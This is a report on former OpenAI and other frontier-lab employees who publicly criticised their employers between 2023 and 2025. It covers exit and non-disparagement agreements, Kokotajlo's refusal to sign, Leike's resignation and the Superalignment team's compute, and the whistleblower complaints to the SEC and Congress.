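# Public criticism of frontier AI labs by former employees, 2023 to 2025

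## Who the critics were and what they had worked on

Between 2023 and 2025, a small number of people left the companies building the most advanced AI systems and then publicly criticised them. Most had worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and most came from research, safety or policy. Some had studied how to keep very capable AI under human control, some had worked on making products safe to release, and others had advised on governance. They complained that safety work was given lower priority than product launches. They also criticised weak security, the use of copyrighted text, contracts that kept former staff from speaking out, and a plan to change OpenAI's legal structure.

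Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are usually called frontier labs.

### What outsiders can see of a frontier lab

Outsiders can use a lab's products and read what it chooses to publish, but they can see little else. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, developers keep to themselves much of what they know about their training data, the safety problems that came up during development and their models' results on internal tests. They have some legitimate reasons for this, such as protecting intellectual property and security. Universities can't easily check the work by repeating it, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public, so an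 outside researcher may be studying a model that the lab has already surpassed.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5, while xAI, new to the index, scored 14. The comparison between years is rough because the researchers had rewritten many of the indicators and changed the set of companies. Companies that fill in their own reports also tend to score higher than those that leave the researchers to find the information. The more useful finding here is that labs publish many safety test results but tend not to describe their methods in enough detail for anyone else to repeat the tests.

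Labs also use their own models internally to write code and run experiments. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) described outside oversight of this use as limited. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and submit quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a description of how a model has been used, including in the developer's own work. Neither specifies what information about internal use a developer must disclose, and neither existed in 2024, when most of the critics first spoke. Outsiders who are given access can find real problems. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring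 and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo and other current and former lab employees (2024) argued that labs had only weak obligations to share safety information with governments and none to share it with the public, so employees were among the few people who could hold them to account. The signatories were hardly neutral, but the later studies support their premise about who holds the information. Still, any one employee may have only part of that information, since a researcher may know a great deal about one team's computing budget and almost nothing about what the board discussed.

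### OpenAI's nonprofit and its Charter

Unlike critics of most companies, OpenAI's critics could measure their employer against a written promise. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In its Charter, which *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) dates to 2018, OpenAI promised to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

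The Charter also makes more demanding commitments than an ordinary mission statement. OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", which means it is obliged to put humanity's interests before its own. It also promised to stop competing with and start helping any other project that came close to AGI first, if that project had similar values and a concern for safety. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

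Then came the need for money. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a profit-making company, OpenAI LP, explaining that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. The design worked like this:

- The nonprofit's board controlled the company, whose first obligation was to the Charter.
- Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed cap, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. For the first investors the cap was 100 times their money, so a stake of $10 million could pay out at most $1 billion.
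- Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.
- Every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting that the Charter came first, even if it cost them some or all of their stake.

The board could also dismiss the chief executive. Salib (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that the board could declare that OpenAI had reached AGI, at which point outside partners would lose their rights to use the technology. That mattered most to Microsoft, which made its first $1 billion investment in 2019, according to Chan, Beaty and O'Brien (2024) in *Sam Altman is ‘perverting’ OpenAI’s mission, Elon Musk claims in lawsuit*.

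On paper, a small group of people without shares could overrule everyone with shares. OpenAI later complained, in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, that the board could not directly consider the interests of those who would finance the work. A disputed restructuring followed, and since October 2025 a foundation has controlled a public benefit corporation in which it holds 26% (OpenAI, *Our structure*). Altman (2026) lists five principles for the company in *Our principles*, and they don't include the earlier pledge to stop competing with a safer project.

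OpenAI's workforce had changed well before its structure did. OpenAI LP grew from around 100 employees in March 2019 to 770 by November 2023. *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024) described a clash of cultures between early staff, who came from AI research and safety, and the hundreds who joined after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, often from product, sales and marketing. Most of the later critics came from the research and safety side.

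### The board crisis of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The company's announcement (OpenAI, 2023) accused him of being "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. By the end of Monday 747 of the 770 employees, or 97%, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reversed the decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, also signed, having just apologised for his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the company announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return, as PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (2023) reported, and only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat among the four directors who had dismissed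 him. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. In the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than any concern about product safety or security, and concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Salib, a law professor, thought the resignations of safety staff that spring made it harder to see the affair as mere corporate politics. The 97% figure is a poor measure of how many employees were satisfied with OpenAI's safety work, because the letter was about Altman and the directors and circulated while the company looked close to collapse.

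### Equity, and two kinds of contract

People who join a start-up often accept a lower salary in return for equity, a share in the company's value that could be worth millions if the company does well. They earn it in instalments, and the part they have already earned under their contract is called vested equity. New employees usually wait a year for the first quarter, but OpenAI abolished that delay in December 2025, according to Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*. Under its original structure, OpenAI paid staff in "profit participation units", which are claims on future profits, instead of ordinary shares, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI isn't selling equity*.

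Vested equity in a private company is hard to turn into cash because there is no stock exchange on which to sell it. Staff usually wait for a tender offer, an organised sale on terms the company sets. In December 2024, Fortune (2024) reported on one in which roughly 400 current and former OpenAI employees could sell to the Japanese investor SoftBank at $210 a share. SoftBank planned to buy up to $1.6 billion worth, or about $4 million per person on average. Only people whose units were more than two years old could take part. A company that decides who may sell, and when, therefore has some leverage over former employees even if it never takes back the equity they have earned.

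A company may also ask departing employees to sign an exit agreement, in which they usually give up any legal claims against the company. Some exit agreements also include a promise not to criticize the company. That promise is easy to confuse with the ordinary duty to keep secrets, but the difference matters in nearly every case that follows.

A confidentiality agreement prohibits a person from disclosing non-public information learned at work. It would prohibit them from saying "The lab finished training its next model in March" if the lab had not announced this, even though the sentence doesn't insult the lab.

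A non-disparagement clause forbids a person from criticizing the company, even on the basis of public facts. For example, someone bound by one could not say that the lab's published safety plan is too weak.

The US Congress defined confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses separately in *117th Congress Public Law 224*, a 2022 statute on sexual harassment and assault cases. In Mintz's *Practical Policies Disparage Me Not* (2025), employment lawyers explained that defamation requires a false statement of fact, whereas they draft non-disparagement clauses broadly enough to cover true statements and opinions. Truth is therefore no defence to a breach of a non-disparagement clause. A former employee bound only by a confidentiality clause can still publicly criticise the lab's conduct if the evidence is already public, but someone bound by both clauses can't safely do so.

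### Who counts as a critic

A named critic here is a former employee who has publicly criticized their former lab's conduct under their own name. Each person counts once, even if they wrote an essay, signed a letter and testified.

The rule excludes six of the thirteen people who signed the "right to warn" letter, because they did so anonymously. It also excludes employees who complain while still in the job, and directors such as Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's 2023 board but never worked for the company. A warning that AI in general is dangerous doesn't qualify, and neither does a resignation on its own. Sutskever's departure in May 2024, for example, would not have made him a named critic without some public complaint about OpenAI. The rule therefore undercounts discontent, since some people show it by leaving. Anthropic exists because a group of OpenAI employees with safety concerns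 left to start a rival, as Goldman noted.

This report counts critics regardless of whether they were right or disinterested. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, two former OpenAI employees who signed the letter, now work at Anthropic, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. Their jobs at a competitor are a reason to look for confirmation of their allegations, though people who know how to make AI safer have few places to work outside the labs.

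The main cases, in order of date:

- May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, leaves Google to warn about AI, but says that Google has acted responsibly and so falls outside the count.
- May 2024: Daniel Kokotajlo, of OpenAI's governance team, explains that he quit after losing trust in its leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly.
- 17 May 2024: Jan Leike, co-head of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people, writes that safety has "taken a backseat to shiny products".
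- 22 May 2024: Gretchen Krueger, an OpenAI policy researcher, announces her departure and warns that technology companies can weaken their critics by dividing them.
- 4 June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of the Superalignment team, links his dismissal to a memo he wrote about weak security, a link that OpenAI denies.
- 4 June 2024: Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish the "right to warn" letter, seven of them under their own names.
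- 17 September 2024: William Saunders, also formerly of the Superalignment team, tells a US Senate subcommittee about gaps in OpenAI's internal security.
- 23 October 2024: Suchir Balaji, who had helped to gather OpenAI's training data, accuses the company of breaking copyright law.
- 23 October 2024: Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, leaves and writes that no frontier lab is ready for it, OpenAI included.
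- 11 April 2025: Twelve former OpenAI employees ask a federal court to accept a brief against removing the nonprofit's control.
- October 2025: Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, argues in *The New York Times* that the public should not take its safety claims on trust.

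## OpenAI's exit agreements and Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, he refused to sign a document that most departing employees had accepted. It would have forbidden him from ever criticising the company, and by refusing he risked losing all the equity he had earned. Few people outside OpenAI knew of the arrangement before May 2024, because everyone who signed had promised to keep it secret.

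### How the paperwork worked

OpenAI held its employees' equity through a company called Aestas. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC*, dated 10 April 2023, gave anyone who left 60 days to sign a general release of claims, a promise not to sue over anything that had happened up to then. If they didn't sign, OpenAI would cancel their equity units, including vested ones, and they would have to return any payouts received since leaving.

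The clause doesn't mention criticism. An employee who read it closely would probably have expected to give up only the right to sue. But the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which gave OpenAI broad discretion to add other terms.

Employees saw those terms when they resigned. In a standard letter, OpenAI (2024) told them that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Diane Yoon, the vice-president of people, and Jason Kwon, the general counsel, signed the letter. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release for the company. An employee who signed it agreed to the following:

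- They gave up almost every legal claim against OpenAI, and in return they kept their vested equity. OpenAI offered nothing that they hadn't already earned.
- They would not make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any outsider in a way calculated to harm its reputation. This promise had no end date.
- They would keep the terms of the release secret "now and forever". They could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant or close family, but if one of those people told somebody else, the employee was liable.
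- If they broke these promises, OpenAI could claim damages, take back the equity and recover its legal fees.

Employees had seven days to sign the release before it became void, although the holding company's rules allowed 60. Anyone who wanted a lawyer to read the papers first had to ask OpenAI for more time. The news site Vox, which obtained hundreds of pages of these documents, described two former employees who did so. One asked for an extra week, and a company representative replied that the employee had to sign within seven days. The other asked for two weeks and was warned that not signing "could impact your equity".

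Most departing employees gave in and signed. One man found a lawyer and turned down the first version. OpenAI then sent him new papers that did not mention cancelling his units. Instead, it warned that if he didn't sign, he could not take part in future tender offers, which were almost his only chance to sell. As Vox pointed out, his equity depended on his signature just as much as before, but OpenAI could still truthfully claim that it had never taken anyone's equity away.

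Vox also reported that the holding company's documents let OpenAI wipe out the vested equity of any employee it dismissed. Under the Aestas agreement, however, dismissal alone wasn't enough, and OpenAI needed one of several listed grounds. But one of those grounds was the company's own good-faith judgement that keeping the person as a member would be "materially adverse" to its interests, which a company could easily apply to a public critic.

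The ban on criticism seems to be older than the threat to equity. Kwon told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019, the year OpenAI set up its for-profit company. A former employee who worked there in 2017, when OpenAI was purely a nonprofit and had no equity to give, recalled a non-disparagement agreement with no financial threat attached.

### Why Kokotajlo refused

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecast AI progress. By June 2024 he put the chance of AGI arriving by 2027 at 50%, and the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%, according to a *New York Times* report. These estimates are unusually alarming, and someone who holds them will set a standard for responsible behaviour that few companies racing to build AGI could have met.

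By his own account, Kokotajlo told Sam Altman in 2023 that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" by spending more on guarding against risks and less on making its models more capable. Kokotajlo said that Altman claimed to agree but that not much changed. When he resigned the following April, Kokotajlo told his team by email that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence, and that "the world isn't ready, and we aren't ready."

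Kokotajlo's vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million. He estimated that this was about 85% of everything his family owned, in a thread started by the user simeon_c on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. These figures imply that the family owned about $2 million in total and would have had roughly $300,000 left without the equity.

Kokotajlo was prepared to give up $1.7 million rather than sign. He wrote that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company in future, but that he didn't yet know what he would say and was "a bit scared of media attention". He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining, so refusing to sign left him free to state opinions about OpenAI but not to disclose its secrets.

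At first even well-informed readers didn't understand what he had given up. One participant in the same discussion assumed that Kokotajlo meant either unvested equity, which people normally lose when they quit, or an extra severance payment. The participant later added a correction saying that OpenAI had tied vested equity to the agreement.

### The Vox reports and Altman's apology

In mid-May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led the Superalignment team, resigned within hours of each other, and outsiders wondered why former staff said so little about it. On 17 May the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper offered an explanation in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), which described the lifelong ban on criticism, the secrecy clause and the threat to vested equity. Kokotajlo was the only former employee she named as having refused to sign. He could say so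 publicly because the secrecy clause bound only those who had signed.

Piper wrote that Kokotajlo had to surrender his equity. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Former employees told Piper that this was a change from the policy as they understood it. When she asked the company whether the policy had changed, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." *The New York Times* later used more careful wording, reporting that Kokotajlo had been prepared to forfeit the money.

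Altman apologised the next day. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, repeated that OpenAI had never used it, and wrote that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He said the company had been fixing the paperwork for about a month.

On 22 May Vox published documents that made Altman's denial hard to accept. He had signed the Aestas agreement of April 2023 three times, once for the OpenAI entity that managed the holding company and twice as the legal representative of its members. The agreement's cancellation clause is on page 51. Vox asked whether the signatures contradicted the denial, and OpenAI did not answer.

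Altman's signatures make him responsible for the clause but don't prove he had read it. The agreement required a release of claims but didn't mention criticism, and other executives signed the exit papers that banned it, so Altman may not have known that OpenAI was using the clause to demand silence. It is harder to believe he didn't know the company could cancel vested equity, when equity made up most of many employees' pay.

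Kwon told staff that "the team did catch this ~month ago", which puts the discovery at around the time of Kokotajlo's departure, and he took the blame for it going unnoticed for so long. The bigger problem with this explanation is that Kwon himself had signed a letter telling a departing employee, in one plain sentence, to sign a release or lose their units. The human resources staff who were warning people about their equity that spring evidently knew about it too. One of them wrote that the company was "just doing things by the book".

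Vox reported threats and pressure, but no case in which OpenAI had cancelled vested equity. That supports the company's claim that it never did so, but it is only a partial defence, because OpenAI would not have needed to cancel the equity of anyone who signed under threat.

### The release messages of 23 May

On 23 May OpenAI began writing to former employees. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it told them that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Those terms also protected Kokotajlo's equity. The company promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. A spokesperson said the old language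 "doesn't reflect our values or the company we want to be".

Former employees received different emails from OpenAI, which some compared in the comments under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a LessWrong post written to find out who was still under the agreement. In one, OpenAI said it did "not intend to enforce the Agreement", which seemed to cover all its terms. Another released the recipient only from the non-disparagement clause and a ban on soliciting OpenAI's people or business.

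This difference mattered because of the secrecy clause. A former employee with the narrower release could now criticise OpenAI but could not safely mention that they had been forbidden to. The person who had worked there in 2017 noticed the problem and asked human resources for permission before speaking publicly. Others may not have thought to ask or found it easier to keep quiet.

There was also some doubt about whether an email was enough, because the exit agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides. Beth Barnes, a former employee who had gone on to lead research at METR, thought the legal status of her email was unclear. In practice, OpenAI would have had difficulty making a case against anyone it had already released in writing. The agreement also treated waiving a term separately from amending one, and didn't require two signatures for a waiver. But waiving one term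 left the others in place unless the company expressly said otherwise, so the people with the narrower email were right to be careful about the secrecy clause.

The post suggested that OpenAI had left many people out of its releases, since more than 500 former employees might have signed and only five had publicly reported being released. Piper replied in the comments that she was confident the company had released nearly everyone. About half a dozen people she had already been in touch with all later told her they were free, and so did many others. The only exceptions that she knew of were people with mutual agreements, including Sutskever and probably the OpenAI leaders who had left to found Anthropic. People who had signed before 2019 didn't always get an email, but OpenAI released them if they asked. Piper's direct contacts are better evidence than the shortage of public announcements,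 since most people have little reason to announce that they may now criticise a former employer.

### What OpenAI could still do with the equity

After the release messages, OpenAI still decided when former employees could sell their equity and how much they could sell. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (11 June 2024) described three tender offers since 2021. In at least two of them, current employees could sell up to $10 million each, but former employees only up to $2 million. Former employees also typically had to wait months longer to sell.

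People who had joined a competitor couldn't take part in the tender offers and sold through separate private deals. OpenAI said the law required it to give everyone in a tender offer the same information, which had included details of unannounced deals with Microsoft. That is a good reason to exclude a rival's employees, but it doesn't explain the treatment of people who had gone to a university or a nonprofit. For them, OpenAI said it wanted to see how much current staff would sell first and didn't want to delay those sales.

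Some former employees were more worried about another clause in the Aestas agreement, which let OpenAI buy out anyone who had left, at any time, for cash at "fair market value". Employees told CNBC that they had reported that value as $0 on tax forms when they received their units, and they wanted to know whether the company could now take the units for nothing. This fear may have been exaggerated, because a unit's value for tax purposes when it is granted can differ from its value years later. OpenAI replied that it had never required anyone to sell at $0.

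In late May one former employee asked OpenAI in writing whether it would ever exclude people from tender offers or force them to sell, and he was still waiting for an answer when he spoke to CNBC. Another, who resigned in early June, wrote on OpenAI's internal Slack that after hearing the leadership's responses "my trust in them has been completely broken". OpenAI said publicly that all eligible current and former employees had been able to sell at the same price, regardless of where they worked or what they had signed, but OpenAI decided who was eligible. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, thought OpenAI was playing hardball but that many other private companies kept as much discretion over their shares.

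Later that June OpenAI told staff that current and former employees would be able to take part equally. The next sale, to SoftBank in December 2024, was close to equal but not fully so. *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024) reported that everyone eligible could offer up to $10 million of stock, but current employees had priority if there weren't enough buyers. Former employees were sure of selling only $2 million, the old limit. The priority rule could easily have mattered, because eligible holders had about $400 million more stock than SoftBank had agreed to buy. OpenAI has since let former employees sell again. CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* described a purchase of about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff.

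### Whether the agreements were enforceable

Barnes had signed the release when she left, assuming that it couldn't possibly apply to true and reasonable statements. After later taking legal advice, she came to understand that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, especially against such statements. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

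The text of the exit agreement shows one weakness. A contract normally requires each side to give the other something, and OpenAI gave departing employees only the equity they had already earned. OpenAI could have argued that the equity had always depended on signing a release, so letting people keep it was worth something. But the rules employees had accepted in advance required a release of claims, not lifelong silence, so OpenAI would have struggled to justify demanding that silence.

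Even a former employee who was likely to win a dispute under the release faced some risk. Disputes went to private arbitration in San Francisco, where the former employee paid half the cost of the proceedings and the loser generally paid the winner's lawyers. A person with most of their savings in OpenAI units might reasonably have decided to avoid a dispute.

People also disagreed about how much the agreement prohibited. Besides the ban on disparagement, it contained a promise not to "interfere with OpenAI's relationship" with its employees, suppliers, investors and others. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* interprets this as covering almost anything that might damage the business. It argues that a former employee who moved into government or safety testing could breach the agreement just by doing the job properly, for example by supporting a regulation that made OpenAI less valuable.

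Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed one of the agreements and still had a financial interest in the company, thought this was a serious misreading. He took the clause to be about stealing OpenAI's business relationships. He also doubted that people in policy and safety jobs felt constrained in their official work, since they already had good reason not to look partisan. The authors answered that in contracts "interference" usually means anything that disrupts or impairs a business, but added his objection to their post and admitted he might be right.

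Hilton's reading fits the words better, because the clause lists particular relationships and doesn't mention the company's value. But the ban on disparagement could still plausibly have covered a harsh public evaluation of an OpenAI model. Hilton called it "highly inappropriate" for a company developing this technology to have issued the agreements so widely and in secret. He thought their main effect came from how constrained each person felt, because enforcing one would have made OpenAI look terrible. Barnes thought that confidentiality agreements and the labs' informal power did more than these exit agreements to keep former employees silent.

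### The complaint to the SEC and the letters from Congress

In June 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's agreements to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC forbids stopping people from reporting possible securities violations to it, and it can enforce this rule against private companies such as OpenAI. According to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024), the whistleblowers sent a follow-up letter on 1 July asking the SEC to immediately approve an investigation into the earlier agreements and to review OpenAI's efforts to fix them.

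The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. They also alleged that employees had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, keep the agreements secret, and give up the payments Congress had created to reward whistleblowers. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan later quoted these allegations in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2024).

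The 2024 exit release supports some of the complaint's allegations more than others. It expressly allowed former employees to give information to federal agencies, which weakens the first two allegations as they apply to the release. The third is plainly right about secrecy, although the release allowed disclosures required by law. The fourth has some support because employees waived any money they might recover if an agency pursued a claim on their behalf. The complaint also concerned employment agreements, so it can't be judged from the release alone.

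The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the SEC had responded to the complaint. When The Washington Post published *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* in July, it could not determine whether the SEC had opened an investigation, and the agency did not comment.

OpenAI gave Congress more detail after five senators wrote to Altman on 22 July. Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. According to Warren and Trahan's summary of his letter, OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees, told them so in May, and sent a further message with updated documents in July. If "all" is accurate, the company had gone further than in May, when it made an exception for mutual agreements. Kwon added that staff had been able to raise concerns anonymously through an "Integrity Line" since March 2024, and that the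 employee handbook now prohibited retaliation and made clear that people could report to any government agency.

Senator Chuck Grassley's staff asked OpenAI for records twice in July. In a letter of 1 August, Grassley (2024) requested copies of the revised agreements by mid-August.

Warren and Trahan wrote to Altman a week later and gave him until 22 August to reply. They asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board and whether OpenAI had punished anyone for making one. They also asked whether the handbook or an employee's signed agreement would prevail if the two conflicted. That question mattered most for anyone thinking of reporting a problem, because OpenAI could rewrite its handbook whenever it liked but could amend the exit agreement only with both sides' signatures. Their letter wrongly attributes Kokotajlo's phrase about having "lost confidence"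 in OpenAI to the open letter that he and other employees published in June, when he had written it in his resignation email.

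## Departures from OpenAI's safety teams in 2024: Leike, Krueger and Aschenbrenner

On 17 May 2024, the day Vox revealed OpenAI's exit agreements, Jan Leike explained on X why he had just left the company. Leike had been OpenAI's head of alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and had run the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, published her own criticism on 22 May. OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also worked on Superalignment, in April, and he gave his account in June.

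### What Leike complained about

Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities for quite some time", in a post quoted in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. He wanted the company to put much more effort into preparing for its next models. In *OpenAI Exodus*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI industry closely, took him to mean that OpenAI was neglecting safety well beyond Leike's own team, including the work that the GPT-5 generation would need. Altman replied, agreeing that the company had a lot more to do. But Leike didn't name a decision he had opposed, so outsiders can't tell who was right in any particular argument.

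Leike's best-known complaint was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported that he dated this to "the past years", so he wasn't only describing the aftermath of the board crisis. As a senior manager, he was in a good position to know, but he gave no examples and there is no agreed way to measure a safety culture, so it's hard to treat his complaint as more than an informed judgement.

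Leike also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and had sometimes struggled for compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models. The complaint about compute was much easier to check, because OpenAI had publicly promised a specific amount.

### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's compute

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company promised that over the next four years it would use 20% of the compute it had secured so far to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. Leike called this "not a small amount" at the time, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

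The promise was less firm than it sounded. OpenAI pledged the computing power to work on the problem, not specifically to the team, which it called its "chief" bet while expecting many other teams to contribute. The 20% was also a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would shrink as a share of the total whenever the company bought more chips. Nobody had settled how to spread it over the four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team who said it could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and nearly everything in the fourth year.

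If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, it would have had to give alignment research 80 units over four years under the most generous reading. Under the other two, it would have had to give only 20, and it could have kept its promise by providing as little as 3 units in the first three years and the rest in the fourth.

About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budgets. The sources said senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn. The team still published some research, including experiments in December 2023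 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the team had been short from the start. If so, the shortage can't have begun as a punishment for Sutskever's vote against Altman. Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their vested equity, and some may have shared Leike's grievances. Kahn doesn't report how often OpenAI refused flex requests from other teams, which would help show whether it was neglecting safety or was short of chips.

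Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by *The New Yorker* in April 2026, reported that the team had received only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware. If that refers to the compute secured by July 2023, the team got 1 or 2 of the 100 units in the example. Even at 5 units a year, it would have received about 4 in the ten months it existed.

There is strong evidence that the Superalignment team never got the compute that most people thought OpenAI had promised it, but it is less clear that OpenAI broke the promise as written. The promise covered four years, until July 2027, and work by other teams could count towards the total. Outsiders can't check this without figures from OpenAI. However, the most lenient reading requires OpenAI to have planned to provide most of the team's compute in the fourth year, and OpenAI shut the team down in the first.

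### The reply from Altman and Brockman, and the end of the team

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike in a joint post. They thanked him and wrote that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model", but didn't mention the 20%. As Kahn summarised it, they favoured rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was developing over theoretical work on how to make much more powerful models safe.

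Altman and Brockman answered the complaint about priorities with a view that some researchers hold, that people learn more about AI safety by testing actual systems than by theorising about future ones. But OpenAI had taken a different position ten months earlier, when it announced that its existing methods would not work on superintelligence and that it needed scientific breakthroughs. Altman and Brockman didn't explain what had changed.

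By then OpenAI had told the roughly 25 people left on the Superalignment team that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. It described this as integrating them into its wider research arm. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was more sympathetic to the change than most commentators, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a familiar pattern at technology companies, in which executives lose interest in a safety team, cut its funding, then dissolve it while announcing that its work is now everyone's responsibility.

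On 28 May OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its own directors, and announced that it had begun training its next leading model, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. Safety researchers kept leaving, and in August Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had gone, as Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI*.

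Salib saw the resignations as evidence that OpenAI had clearly abandoned safety. He argued that people so worried about AI would not have given up such good jobs for any other reason, since Leike and Sutskever could easily have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable. The argument is more convincing for Leike than for Sutskever, who wrote on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". But Leike was able to continue his research at Anthropic, which he joined before the end of May, and the move gave him a stake in how OpenAI compared with its rival.

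### Krueger's wider criticism

Krueger announced her departure on 22 May. She wrote that she had given notice on 14 May, a few hours before she heard that Sutskever and Leike were leaving, and had made the decision independently. That makes her a more useful witness than someone who resigned because Leike did, although she had read his complaints by the time she published hers.

Krueger shared Leike's concerns and added others. In a post that appears in Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, she wrote that OpenAI needed to improve how it made decisions, held people accountable, kept records and enforced its own policies. She also wanted it to do more about the effects of its technology on inequality, rights and the environment. Leike had written mostly about preparing for future models, while Krueger's concerns applied just as much to ChatGPT as it was in 2024. Someone who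 did not believe superintelligence was possible could have agreed with nearly all of them.

People who worry about AI's present harms and people who worry about catastrophe often see each other as a distraction. Krueger insisted that nobody should misread these concerns as "narrow, speculative, or disconnected", and she warned that technology companies can divide and so weaken the people who try to hold them to account. Goldman took this to suggest that OpenAI was doing so, but Krueger had written about "tech companies in general" and didn't accuse OpenAI directly. She also acknowledged that many of her colleagues were still working on policy and ethics there.

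Krueger gave no example of a decision OpenAI had handled badly or a policy it had failed to enforce. Her posts show that a policy researcher in a different part of the company had developed concerns similar to Leike's, but not how serious the failings were.

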